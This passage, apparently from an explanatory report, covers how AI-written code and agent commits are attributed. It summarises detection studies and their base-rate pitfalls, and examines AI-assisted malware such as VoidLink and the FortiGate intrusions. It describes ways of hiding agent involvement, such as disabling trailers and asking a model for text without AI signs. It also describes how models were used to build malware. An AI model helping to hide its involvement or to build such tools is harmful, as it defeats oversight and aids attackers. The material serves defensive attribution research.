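|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the model (JavaScript) | 20 | 4.3 | 88.5% | 3.3 |
| Name the programmer (Code Jam) | 1,600 | 10.6 | 92.8% | 9.5 |

The 20 models are not equally likely in practice. Suppose one popular model writes half of all code and the other 19 share the rest equally. Learning that the popular model wrote a file then gives one bit of information, while learning that a particular one of the other 19 wrote it gives 5.2 bits. As with the random seeds, an unusual choice is more informative than a common one.

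A larger difference is that the 10.6 bits identify a programmer, while the 4.3 bits identify a model, which helps to find a person only if the investigator also knows who uses which model. If 1,600 suspects were spread evenly over the 20 models, and each was known to use only one, naming the model would cut the list to 80. Suspects who switch between models, or whose habits the investigator doesn't know, would stay on the list. Without a list of suspects, singling out one of the 235,000 people in Anthropic's sample of Claude Code sessions would take another 17.8 bits, more than either classifier could supply.

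Sometimes an investigator only needs to know which product wrote the code. Guo and colleagues mention licensing audits and tracing the source of a security flaw, where the next step is to examine other code from the same model. Identifying the model can also contradict a suspect's account, for instance if a student admits to using one assistant but the homework strongly resembles another's output. It would help much more in identifying a person if only one group had access to the model, as with a privately tuned one, but a classifier could recognise such a model only with samples of its output.

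If investigators can name a model that runs on a company's servers, they at least know whose records to request. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no such records.

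## Recognising agent-written changes in real repositories

The classifiers that identify which model wrote the code work on isolated programs. In a real project, an agent's code usually arrives as a change to existing files, with a written explanation and a record of who submitted it and when. In experiments, the explanation identifies agents much better than the code does. Even so, when agents write only a small share of the changes, most of the changes a detector flags are not theirs.

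### What a repository holds besides code

Every commit stores a message, the author's name and email address, a time, and the lines added and removed in each file. A pull request adds a title, a description, the name of the branch (the separate copy of the project where the work was done) and any discussion with reviewers. An analyst can measure how long the messages are, how many files a change touches, how evenly the changed lines are spread across those files, and what time of day someone submitted it.

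Many agents also label their work. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the signs that dozens of agents leave on GitHub. Some agents commit from their own accounts, and others add a commit trailer or use branch names that start with `codex/` or `copilot/`. Projects may also contain instruction files for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`.

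Several tools let users turn off the labels that agents add to their changes, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files with a rule against signing commits. Without a label, an agent's behavioural fingerprint remains, which is the set of recurring patterns in how it works and describes its changes.

### Telling five agents apart

Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, tested whether features of a pull request can identify the agent that wrote it. Ghaleb measured 41 features in 33,580 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and used them to train XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trained model identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%.

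That average mostly reflects Codex, which made 65% of the pull requests. F1 was 99% for Codex and Copilot but 67% for Claude Code, which had only 458 pull requests. The classifier misclassified 137 of those as Devin's. If each agent counted equally, the average would be about 89%.

The January study also had a flaw, which Ghaleb identified in *AgenTag* in August. The classifier's most important feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and a trailer adds a line to the message. Copilot's share of multi-line messages was 55% with trailers and 2% without them, so the classifier had partly learned to detect trailers.

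Codex's messages are unusually short, although the January study had also described them as extensive and multi-line. The classifier used message length to recognise Codex, but a feature's importance does not show whether an agent scores high or low on it.

For *AgenTag*, Ghaleb removed text that identified the agents before measuring anything, deleting trailers, then links and template text that advertise a tool, and finally any other mention of a tool's name. A neural network then learned to place pull requests by the same agent close together, and it assigned each new one to the agent whose average position was nearest.

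| Evidence | F1 across the five agents |
|---|---|
| Added code | 58.9% |
| Commit messages | 77.1% |
| Title and description | 82.5% |
| The 41 measured features | 84.7% |
| All text | 89.0% |
| All text and measured features | 90.9% |
| All of the above and added code | 90.7% |

These scores come from a sample that limited each of the larger agents to 2,500 pull requests. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and none scored above 59% alone. Adding the code to all the other features did not help.

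The table below lists each agent's habits and the F1 score for that agent before and after Ghaleb removed the agents' self-identification. The scores are based on text alone and the natural mix of agents.

| Agent | Typical habit | F1 with labels | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Very short commit messages (median 35 characters) | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Copilot | Opens 97% of pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan" | 98.5% | 97.1% |
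| Devin | Long messages, often with a standard prefix such as "feat:" | 94.5% | 87.8% |
| Cursor | Plain descriptions with few headings or bullet points | 83.2% | 73.9% |
| Claude Code | Long messages (median 231 characters): a summary, then bullet points | 71.7% | 44.6% |

Overall, removing the labels lowered F1 only from 97.3% to 94.7%, so most of the signal came from the agents' habits. Claude Code's score fell far more than the others', to 44.6%. Claude Code commits under its user's own account, and AIDev, the public dataset that Ghaleb used, finds its pull requests by looking for the trailer. A classifier that sees the trailer therefore has the same information that was used to identify those pull requests, which makes 44.6% the fairer estimate for Claude Code. A user can make this agent hard to recognise by switching off the setting that adds the trailer.

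### Why code matters less than it does for people

Research on human programmers identified authors from the code itself, above all from its syntax. Ghaleb suggests that agents differ less in their code because their makers optimise them to write conventional code. How an agent reports its work, by contrast, depends partly on templates specific to its product.

The difference between identifying agents and identifying human authors is probably smaller than it looks. Most studies of human authors used contest entries, which have no commit messages, so they never compared messages with code as evidence. When Ravich and Fire studied commits to the Linux kernel, much of the signal for human developers also came from the messages.

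Ghaleb's test may also have underestimated how much the code reveals about its author. The language models that processed the code read only the first 4,000 characters of each change, and Ghaleb did not train them further for the task. Classifiers trained on thousands of complete programs are much better at identifying which model wrote the code. A change to an existing file provides less evidence, because it may be only a few lines long and the agent may have copied the surrounding style. A much larger study of commits has since tested the code in such changes more thoroughly, with similar results.

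### Agent commits among millions of human ones

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, asked whether a detector could recognise individual agent commits without their labels. They chose 1,226 GitHub projects that were at least five years old and still active, and collected 7.8 million commits from three 15-month periods. One period came before AI assistants, one after they arrived, and one, from June 2025 to August 2026, after coding agents became available.

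The researchers counted a commit as an agent's if it came from a known agent account or contained a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line. This produced about 170,000 agent commits, 83% of them by Claude Code. They left out Codex because its commits have neither sign. They then deleted every line that credited a tool and replaced other tool names with a placeholder. They trained the detectors on some projects and tested them on others, so the detectors could not succeed by recognising a project.

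The best detector counted words, giving more weight to rare ones. Its ROC AUC was 0.859, and it did equally well when given only the commit messages. Given only the changed code, its AUC was 0.716. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with 16 labelled examples and no special training, reached 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits, about the same as an XGBoost detector.

Most of this signal comes from length. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had ten. A detector using only the message's word count and the numbers of lines and files changed reached an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.792 for the XGBoost detector, which used 32 features.

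The team then paired each agent commit with a human commit of similar size from the same project, language and month. XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543 for Claude Code, which is close to chance, and from 0.824 to 0.692 for Copilot. The word-counting detector, given only the code, scored 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot. So even the 0.716 from code alone seems to come mostly from agents making bigger changes, and very little from how they write.

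### Why 89% and 33% can both be right

An AUC of 0.859 sounds useful, but agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test. The best detector caught 49.7% of them, and only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were agents' work. Since precision is correct flags divided by all flags, these figures are enough to work out *f*, the share of human commits that the detector wrongly flagged:

0.332 = (0.059 × 0.497) / (0.059 × 0.497 + 0.941 × *f*)

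which gives *f* ≈ 0.063. In 1,000 commits, agents made 59 and people made 941. The detector flags 29 of the agents' commits and 59 of the people's, and 29 out of 88 is 33%. A false-alarm rate of 6% is low, but it applies to 16 times as many commits.

The next table changes only the prevalence and holds the detector's two error rates fixed. It is an illustration, since both rates would shift somewhat with a different mix of commits.

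| Share of commits by agents | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 62 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 29 | 59 | 33% |
| 20% | 99 | 50 | 66% |
| 50% | 249 | 32 | 89% |

The last row is the kind of test that most detection research uses, with equal numbers of agent and human samples. Horikawa and colleagues also ran one, on 2,000 commits of each kind. Their detector, built on CodeBERT, a language model for code, used only the commit messages and had a weighted F1 of 78%, close to the 77% that *AgenTag* reports for commit messages. It caught 81% of agent commits and, by the same arithmetic, wrongly flagged about 25% of human ones. Roughly 76% of its flags were correct in the balanced sample, but 17% would be correct if agents wrote 5.9% of the commits.

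*AgenTag*'s best result for separating agents from people was an F1 of 89%, also on balanced data. If the detector's errors fell evenly, it would catch 89% of agent pull requests and flag 11% of human ones. About 34% of its flags would then be correct if agents made 5.9% of the pull requests, almost the same as in the commit study. If agents made 40%, the share EconoTimes reported for September, 84% would be correct. Both studies may have measured their detectors correctly, and their headline figures differ largely because of the mix of items tested.

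Averages can also hide the problem. On the full test, the best detector's weighted F1 was 0.919, but a program that answered "human" every time would have scored about 0.912.

We don't know what share of unlabelled commits in a real investigation come from agents. This is the relevant prevalence for a detector, because labelled commits don't need one.

Some of the commits counted as human were probably unlabelled agent work, so some "false" flags were correct and the true precision is higher than 33%. However, the agent commits in the test had labels until the researchers removed them. A person who hides an agent's involvement may also shorten its messages or tell it to write in a plain, human style, which would make its commits harder to catch.

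### New agents and later months

In the main test, the detectors had seen every agent in training. When the team left one agent out of training, XGBoost's AUC was 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. The word-counting detector, which had done best in the main test, fell to 0.524 for Claude Code, so the vocabulary it had learned from other agents barely helped. With the cut-off chosen on known agents, XGBoost caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, which is worse than one would expect from its AUC.

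Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules scored better, at 0.89 or more. But those agents had between 75 and 1,160 commits each. The detector may also have recognised them by their long commit messages, a feature it had learned from Claude Code's commits.

*AgenTag* partly solves this problem because its method can classify a pull request as coming from none of the familiar agents. For pull requests known to come from agents, it separated an unfamiliar agent from four familiar ones with an average AUC of 0.837. Ghaleb could then add the new agent using ten labelled examples, but the F1 score across the five agents, each counted equally, was only 67%.

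Detectors also get worse over time, though not steadily. Horikawa and colleagues trained one on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. The likely reason is a change in how often Copilot's messages followed a template. The share with an "Initial plan" line dropped from 26% in February 2026 to 9% in April and later rose again. The word-counting detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.733 to 0.631 over 13 months, and training on newer commits raised it to 0.801.

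Over the same period, the unchanged XGBoost detector's precision on Claude Code rose from 3% to 32% because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The detector never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any month. Anyone who used its flags to track the spread of agents would have been badly misled.

### What a flag can justify

A score can help a maintainer decide which commits to look at first. Among the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 32% came from agents, about five times the share in the whole set, but that top 1% contained only 5% of all the agent commits.

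A detector's flag isn't enough to accuse someone of using an agent, because at the best detector's cut-off, two out of three flagged commits had no known link to one. The people most at risk of a false accusation are those who make large changes and explain them at length, which many projects encourage. The risk may grow, because people's commit messages have also become longer. XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.841 when the human commits used for comparison were from 2023 and 2024 to 0.792 when they were recent.

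Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI wrote a pull request to an open-source media player. The pull request changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and had no agent label. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and the contributor replied that AI tools had done only autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but nothing in the repository could prove either side right. A detector might have flagged the change for its size, but that would not have settled who wrote it.

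### Counting agents by their labels

Without a reliable detector, researchers estimate how much agents do by counting labels, and the result depends heavily on which labels they count. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories. As of October 2025, they found 28,154 commits from Claude Code's own account. When they also searched commit messages for its signature lines, the total was 850,157, about 30 times as many.

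Counting pull requests instead of commits almost reverses the ranking of agents. The AIDev dataset contains 814,522 pull requests by Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code, while Khosravani and Mockus found 843 commits by Codex. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can erase the agent's name.

| Where | Period | Share of commits with an agent label |
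|---|---|---|
| Projects with at least one labelled agent commit (Khosravani and Mockus) | December 2025 | 1.6% |
| The same | March 2026 | 6.7% |
| 1,226 established projects (Horikawa and colleagues) | June 2025 to August 2026 | 5.9% |

*Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that projects created after August 2025 rely on agents more than older ones. Among projects with signs of agent use, labelled commits made up more than a fifth of the total in 41% of the new projects and 21% of the older ones.

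All these shares are too low, though nobody knows by how much. Robbes and colleagues found that the median "human" commit added ten lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. They thought such a jump in human output implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without a label. Labelled agent commits grew much less, from 30 lines to 42, so the jump probably isn't just a result of new projects having larger commits whoever writes them.

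Checks of individual pull requests also find missing labels. Ghaleb's search of AIDev's "human" pull requests found explicit signs of AI in 5.0%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports removing 1,044 pull requests, including some by ordinary bots, in a stricter cleaning of the dataset's human group. The audit in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found a missed AI contribution in three of 150 pull requests, or 2%, which is too few cases to contradict the 5%. Such checks can find AI contributions only where some evidence remains.

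Labels can also overstate an agent's part. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 commits with a genuine agent signature and judged that people had written seven of them and credited the agent as co-author. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and found that people made most of the later changes to the agents' code. A count of labelled commits is therefore a lower bound on the commits agents helped with, but it may overstate how many they wrote alone.

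## Estimating team size and skill from AI-written software

Labels and detectors can show that an agent worked on a program, but not how many people directed the agent or how skilled they were. Malware investigators want to know both, because a funded team is more likely than a lone amateur to come back with new tools. They have usually judged an opponent's resources by the scale and quality of its software. In January 2026 this reasoning misled experienced researchers about a program called VoidLink, and they discovered the error only because the program's developer made a mistake.

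### Why good software used to suggest a team

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* recounts that for decades, investigators took sophisticated attacks as a sign of government involvement and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. They looked for more specific signs in the software itself.

| Sign | Why it suggested a funded team | What a coding agent changes |
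|---|---|---|
| Volume of code | One programmer can write and test only so much in a month | An agent can write tens of thousands of lines in a week |
| Several languages | Few people know many languages well | A model can write in all the common ones |
| Consistent engineering | Shared standards need reviewers and managers | An agent can apply a written standard to every file |
| Thorough documentation | A lone attacker has little reason to spend time on it | An agent writes it quickly and can work from it |
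| Fast changes | More people get more done | An agent can outpace a team |

How much a sign is worth depends on how often it would appear if a team had made the program, compared with how often it would appear if one person had:

odds of a team afterwards = odds beforehand × P(sign | team) / P(sign | one person)

Agents can make large, polished code weaker evidence of a funded team. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an investigator believes, before looking at the code, that one in five new malware programs comes from a funded team (odds of 1 to 4), and that 30% of teams' programs are large and polished. If only 0.3% of lone programmers' programs are large and polished, the teams' share is 100 times as large, so finding such a program raises the odds to 25 to 1, a 96% probability of a team. If agents raise the lone programmers' share to 10%, the teams' share is only 3 times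 as large, so the odds become 3 to 4, a 43% probability of a team.

Agents also make the signs of a team less independent of each other. Five independent signs that each favoured a team by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 243 to 1. But a single plan given to an agent can produce the volume, the languages, the documents and the consistent style, so an investigator who multiplies the ratios for those signs would be counting the same evidence several times.

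A funded team can use agents too, and might build far more with them than one person could. Above some higher threshold, the amount of software could therefore again help distinguish a team from an individual. To set that threshold, investigators would need figures on how much software each kind of group now produces, and there seem to be none.

### The first reading of VoidLink

VoidLink is a framework for keeping hidden control of Linux servers, especially cloud servers. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found a small group of unfamiliar samples, many of which still contained debugging information, as unfinished builds often do. VoidLink could recognise five cloud providers and adapt to the security products it found. It had 37 plug-ins, a web dashboard for its users, and rootkits, which hide malware from the operating system's tools.

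*Unveiling VoidLink* (Check Point Research, 2026), published on January 13, referred to "developers" in the plural and credited them with a high level of expertise. It cited their use of Go, Zig, C and React (a toolkit for building web pages) and their knowledge of how operating systems work internally. It took the thorough documentation as a sign that the program was meant to be sold. Check Point's *VoidLink*, written for a wider audience, compared the planning and investment behind the program to those of professional threat actors. Two months later, *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) described the researchers' first assessment more bluntly, saying they had thought VoidLink was probably the product of several people working together for months.

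By the standards of a few years earlier, this was a reasonable reading. Every sign in the table was present.

### Three teams that existed only on paper

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on January 20, describes what the researchers learned from source code, test reports and planning documents that a developer had left in a publicly accessible folder on a server.

At first the documents seemed to confirm that there was a team. The earliest, dated November 27, 2025, set out a 20-week schedule for a Core Team working in Zig, an Arsenal Team working in C and a Backend Team working in Go. The full plan covered 30 weeks. Other files contained coding standards, progress reports and deployment guides.

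The researchers had seen the malware grow much faster than the schedule allowed. A test report dated December 4, one week after the first plan, recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines, or about 12,600 lines a day. By then, somebody had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files.

The folder also contained helper files that TRAE, an AI programming tool made by ByteDance, writes automatically. These files preserved parts of the developer's instructions to TRAE's agent. The developer had supplied design notes and a small existing codebase. The model turned these into an architecture and a plan, with coding rules, for three teams, and the developer then appears to have had the agent carry out the plan. The finished code followed the rules so closely that the researchers had little doubt about where it came from.

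To test this explanation, the researchers gave the leaked specifications to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE and had it build the framework one sprint (a short block of planned work) at a time. The code increasingly resembled VoidLink's in structure and content, though they published no measure of the resemblance. They also skipped the design stage, because the documents already contained the design. The experiment is good evidence that an agent could have written VoidLink from those plans, but it can't show how many people gave the instructions.

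### Which evidence corrected the mistake

The speed of development raised the first doubt, and the helper files then showed where the three teams had come from. Neither clue depended on the style or quality of the code. The claim that a working version existed in early December doesn't rest on the leak alone, because a developer can change the dates on files but not the date VirusTotal receives a copy. In its March digest, Check Point Research attributed the discovery to the developer's lapse in security, not to any analysis of the malware.

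The code did contain signs of AI, however. On January 16, four days before the correction, another security company, Sysdig, published an analysis of the program files. *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%, citing debugging messages in an identical format throughout, decoy replies containing the stock name "John Doe", and component names that all ended in `_v3`. It concluded that a skilled developer had probably designed the architecture and used AI for routine code. The leaked files showed that the model had also done much of the architecture.

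A careful reader of the code could tell that AI had probably helped, but not that it had replaced a team. To conclude that, the reader would also have needed to know how long the work took and who or what wrote the plan.

The corrected account also has weak points. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, knows of victims dating back to September 2025, two months before the earliest leaked plan. It reconciles the dates by assuming that the victims had version 1.0 and the plans were for version 2.0. If so, the second version took one week to build, with the first to draw on.

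The number of people is less certain than the use of AI. In January, Check Point Research wrote that a single individual was "likely" in charge, and by March it had dropped the word "likely". The main reason to believe in a team was removed when the three teams were found to be a model's invention. But two or three people sharing an agent could have left the same files, so this finding isn't direct evidence of one person.

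One developer doesn't mean a one-person operation, either. Cisco Talos tracks the group that has used VoidLink against victims as UAT-9921 and believes, with medium confidence, that the group has been active since 2019. Talos couldn't establish how separate the developers were from the attackers. Check Point Research advises analysts to assume from the start that AI may have helped to write a piece of malware. That seems sensible, as long as analysts don't also assume by default that one person with an agent wrote it.

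### Four views of the same developer's skill

Analysts also disagree about how skilled VoidLink's developer was. Elastic, a software and security company, obtained a separate collection of the rootkits' source code and attributed it to the same Chinese-speaking threat actor. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* traces the rootkits through at least four generations.

One file had a list of changes in five phases, from fixing security flaws to adding defences, with a numbered tag on each fix. Elastic's researchers thought this looked like a series of requests to a chatbot. They also found comments that explained very simple steps, and notes such as "Approach 2" that resembled a model's written reasoning. But somebody had compiled the rootkits for particular versions of Linux, written real server addresses into the instructions and gone through ten versions of a component that hides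 network connections. Elastic concluded that a person had set the requirements and tested the results on real systems while a model wrote and repaired the code. It thought moderate knowledge of Linux was enough.

Sysdig had seen "significant kernel expertise" (knowledge of the core of an operating system) in the same component. Two pieces of evidence show how the companies reached different conclusions.

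The first is the comments, which Sysdig found technically precise and too natural to be machine translations, and counted as a sign of human expertise. Elastic found that they read like a tutorial and counted them as a sign of AI. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model that receives requests in Chinese will usually write fluent comments in Chinese. The comments would then reveal the operator's language but little about their ability.

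The second is a workaround that gives VoidLink access to a function Linux has withheld since version 5.7, which rootkits had used to locate parts of the kernel. Sysdig took the developer's awareness of this change as a sign of genuine kernel knowledge. Elastic describes the workaround as the standard method, made popular by earlier public rootkits, so a model could easily have learned it from them.

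Check Point Research, which had seen the plans, thought the developer capable and disciplined. Downing, in *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, thought the developer less careful. The program's start-up messages are numbered by phase, but phase 7 is missing and two different functions are both labeled phase 5. Professional malware developers normally remove such messages, so Downing inferred that people had done little checking. Both opinions can be right, because a person could write careful specifications without carefully checking the resulting code.

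### What an old formula would have predicted

Software managers have long used formulas to get from lines of code to people. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published one of the best known, COCOMO (the Constructive Cost Model), in 1981, and based it on data from 63 projects. In its basic version, for a small team on familiar work, *L* is the number of lines in thousands:

effort in person-months = 2.4 × *L*^1.05

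duration in months = 2.5 × effort^0.38

people = effort / duration

For VoidLink's 88,000 lines, the effort is 2.4 × 88^1.05, or about 264 person-months. Dividing that by the duration of about 21 months gives about 13 people.

| | Basic COCOMO | Leaked plan | What the timestamps suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 21 months | 20 to 30 weeks | About one week |
| People | 13 | Three teams | Probably one, with an agent |
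| Effort | 264 person-months | Not given | About a quarter of a person-month |

The calculation is only an illustration. COCOMO doesn't count comments, which the 88,000 lines may include. Its setting for software that must work under tight constraints, as kernel code must, would give 776 person-months and 37 people. These choices matter much less than the roughly thousandfold gap between the formula's estimate and the record. Even if one developer had worked full time from the beginning of September, the formula would overstate the effort by a factor of almost 90.

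The formula and the leaked plan agree fairly well, since 13 people would make three teams of four or five. An investigator might have mistaken the plan for confirmation of an estimate based on the code. Boehm's formula comes from projects that people carried out, and the model presumably learned to write project plans from similar projects. The two agree because they describe the same way of working, which the developer of VoidLink did not follow.

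Lawful projects show the same gap, and it is clear who did the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. For new software of that size, basic COCOMO gives about 41 people and three and a half years. A port is easier than new software because the design exists and the old program shows what the new one should do, but that doesn't come close to explaining the difference.

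GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, which Engineer's Codex published in November 2026. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. A large program used to suggest that a paid team had built it, but now it may suggest only that someone had a budget for AI. That is a weaker clue, since some criminals run models on stolen access keys at someone else's expense.

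### How far the problem extends

In another case besides VoidLink, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between mid-January and mid-February 2026. Amazon's investigators found tools for scanning, stealing passwords, automating connections and displaying results. Amazon's CJ Moses explains in Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) that such a collection would normally point to a well-resourced development team, but one person or a very small group had made it with AI. According to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*, Amazon's team rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker had relied on weak security settings instead of advanced flaws.

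Anthropic's investigators concluded in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". They had seen a lone activist, scattered criminals and a state's spy each keep up campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it says they aren't typical. They show that inferring who is behind an operation from its sophistication can fail badly, but not how often it does.

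Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger set of cases in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of points for the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

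The score includes the actor's technical skill, so the researchers removed that part and compared it with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, which means skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation, at 0.27. The median account used 16 techniques, which the researchers say might have suggested a well-resourced and mature operation five years earlier.

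The study supports the claim that, among people who attack with the help of AI, a wide range of techniques no longer indicates much skill, and skill is a weak guide to how dangerous a person is. But these correlations don't measure how well software reveals the size of a team, because an account is not the same as a person and the score reflects how much concern the use of AI should cause. All 832 accounts also belonged to people whom Anthropic had already caught and whose activity it knew in detail.

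Other evidence suggests that most AI-assisted malware does not come from highly capable attackers. Only 12 of Unit 42's 405 AI-linked samples had reached customers' computers, which is a reason to initially consider it unlikely that a team built a sample found in a public collection.

That finding is out of date, though. According to Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), the data from customers' computers ended in June 2025, about five months before VoidLink's earliest leaked plan. The finding also groups files that involved AI in different ways. Eight of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that researchers think a model partly wrote. Another was ordinary malware posing as a recipe-finding application, counted because of its AI-themed packaging.

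Unit 42 inferred that FunkSec had AI assistance because it produced seven builds in six days under several project names. This is much weaker evidence than VoidLink's speed. Many programmers compile several times a day, and a new build may contain only a small change, whereas nobody types 88,000 lines of working code in a week.

### Who gains from each conclusion

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the threats they describe. Check Point Research's first post on VoidLink ends by recommending Check Point's products, and Unit 42's study repeatedly credits its parent company's products. Alarm about AI attracts attention, and reassurance that existing products can cope helps to sell them. In its write-up of an interview with its own threat intelligence director, Unit 42 refers to a market demand for "AI impact" that drives a cycle of hype.

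Anthropic has a different interest because it sells the model that the attackers used, and a provider's records become more important if people accept that code no longer identifies attackers.

A company's finding can be true even when the company has a commercial interest in it. Check Point Research publicly reversed its reading of VoidLink within a week, although the correction was also the bigger story because it claimed the first documented case of advanced AI-made malware. Claims deserve the most trust when rivals have checked them. Elastic, Sysdig and Ontinue all found signs of AI in VoidLink, but the companies disagree about the developer's skill, and their estimates of it are opinions.

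### When the code looks careless

A script from an attack on June 3, 2026, offers some help in judging whether investigators can still recognise an unskilled attacker by crude work. The security company Huntress recovered the script from a Windows server's logs and reported it on July 8, according to *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026). The attacker had logged in with stolen credentials and used the script to map Active Directory, which records a Windows network's users and computers.

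In Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, the researchers list the features that gave the script away.

- The title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted errors into a chatbot until the script ran.
- The script had five ways of finding the domain controller (the server in charge of the network), where a person would normally write one or two.
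- The last of the five used a made-up example server name that the attacker had never replaced.
- It produced a formatted web page that summarised the theft, which an attacker hardly needs.

An unedited placeholder is stronger evidence of an inattentive operator than a polished program is of a skilled one. An operator can now get polished code from an AI with no effort, but has to read the code and understand what it is for to remove a placeholder. Still, the script would have used the placeholder server name only if the other four methods failed, so a competent attacker in a hurry might not have bothered to change it.

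VoidLink also contained a placeholder, the "John Doe" in its decoy replies, yet Sysdig judged its developer to be skilled. Careless details show that nobody reviewed a piece of code closely, but its developer may still have had the skill to do so.

The attacker's other actions weren't clumsy. The script ran within minutes of the login, and about half an hour later the attacker started a fast tool for copying files to cloud storage. Huntress thinks AI equips mediocre attackers, which may well be true here, but a weak programmer can be an experienced thief. A capable attacker could also leave placeholders in on purpose to look like an amateur, with far less effort than it took to forge the header in Olympic Destroyer.

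### Signs of skill that an agent does not supply

Investigators therefore have to look beyond the program to the decisions around it. The choice of targets seems the most durable sign. In the operations that Anthropic describes, agents did much of the technical work, but people still chose whom to attack and reviewed what the agents had stolen. A narrow, well-informed list of victims reflects knowledge of an industry or government that someone had a reason to acquire. The firewall attacker went after whatever was badly protected. Cisco Talos found that VoidLink's victims were mainly technology companies, but concluded from the broad scanning that the group had no specific targets. Neither pattern suggests a well-briefed team, regardless of how the software looked.

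Testing used to be a good sign of professionalism, but it is becoming a weaker one as AI takes on more of the work. Elastic's evidence of human involvement in VoidLink consisted largely of tests. Rapid7, another security company, found an exposed server where an attacker used generative AI to help try out delivery methods, prepare lures and monitor the results. Anthropic described an espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Tests that need something an agent can't easily get, such as a copy of a victim's unusual equipment, would still suggest money or access.

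Guru and colleagues expect that the main difference between attackers will be how they organise their agents. The highest-scoring actor in their study used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, but this actor had built a system in which an agent carried out one stage of an attack after another on its own. This sign may not last either, since Anthropic notes that anyone can now download frameworks that do much of the same.

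Using AI inside a victim's network may remain a warning sign for longer. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one compromised computer to another, and their average danger score was 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. But the score doesn't measure skill, and the researchers found that people with little skill were increasingly doing such work too.

Operational discipline, the care attackers take to avoid leaving traces, is still hard to delegate completely because a single open folder can undo it. VoidLink's developer wrote detailed coding standards and then left them on a public server. By the old reasoning, the software pointed to a professional organisation, but the public server pointed to an amateur and was a better indication of how many people were involved.

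This sign is biased, however, because investigators see the plans, prompts and schedules only of people who fail to protect them. Check Point Research asked how many other advanced programs had come from AI without leaving such files behind. Nobody can tell from the known cases, because a skilled, careful operator would leave only the finished program, which investigators might still attribute to a team.

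## Tracing the misuse of a model to the person behind it

Investigators can learn little about an operator from a finished program, so they look for related records. VoidLink's developer left some on an open server, but investigators don't always need such a mistake. If the operator used a hosted model, the company running it may have its own copy of the conversation.

### What a provider's records contain

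A model provider's logs record each request, the model's reply, and the account or API key used. An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use the model and lets the company bill the right customer. An analyst can use these logs to follow a person's aims, targets and corrections over weeks, and little of that information remains in the finished code.

The logs can show that the person giving the instructions is not the apparent author. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an account that produced radio stories, staff contracts and social media posts in the Central African Republic. The published material looked like the work of a local station, but the instructions came from a Russian speaker who asked for pro-Russian talking points and for text without the usual signs of AI.

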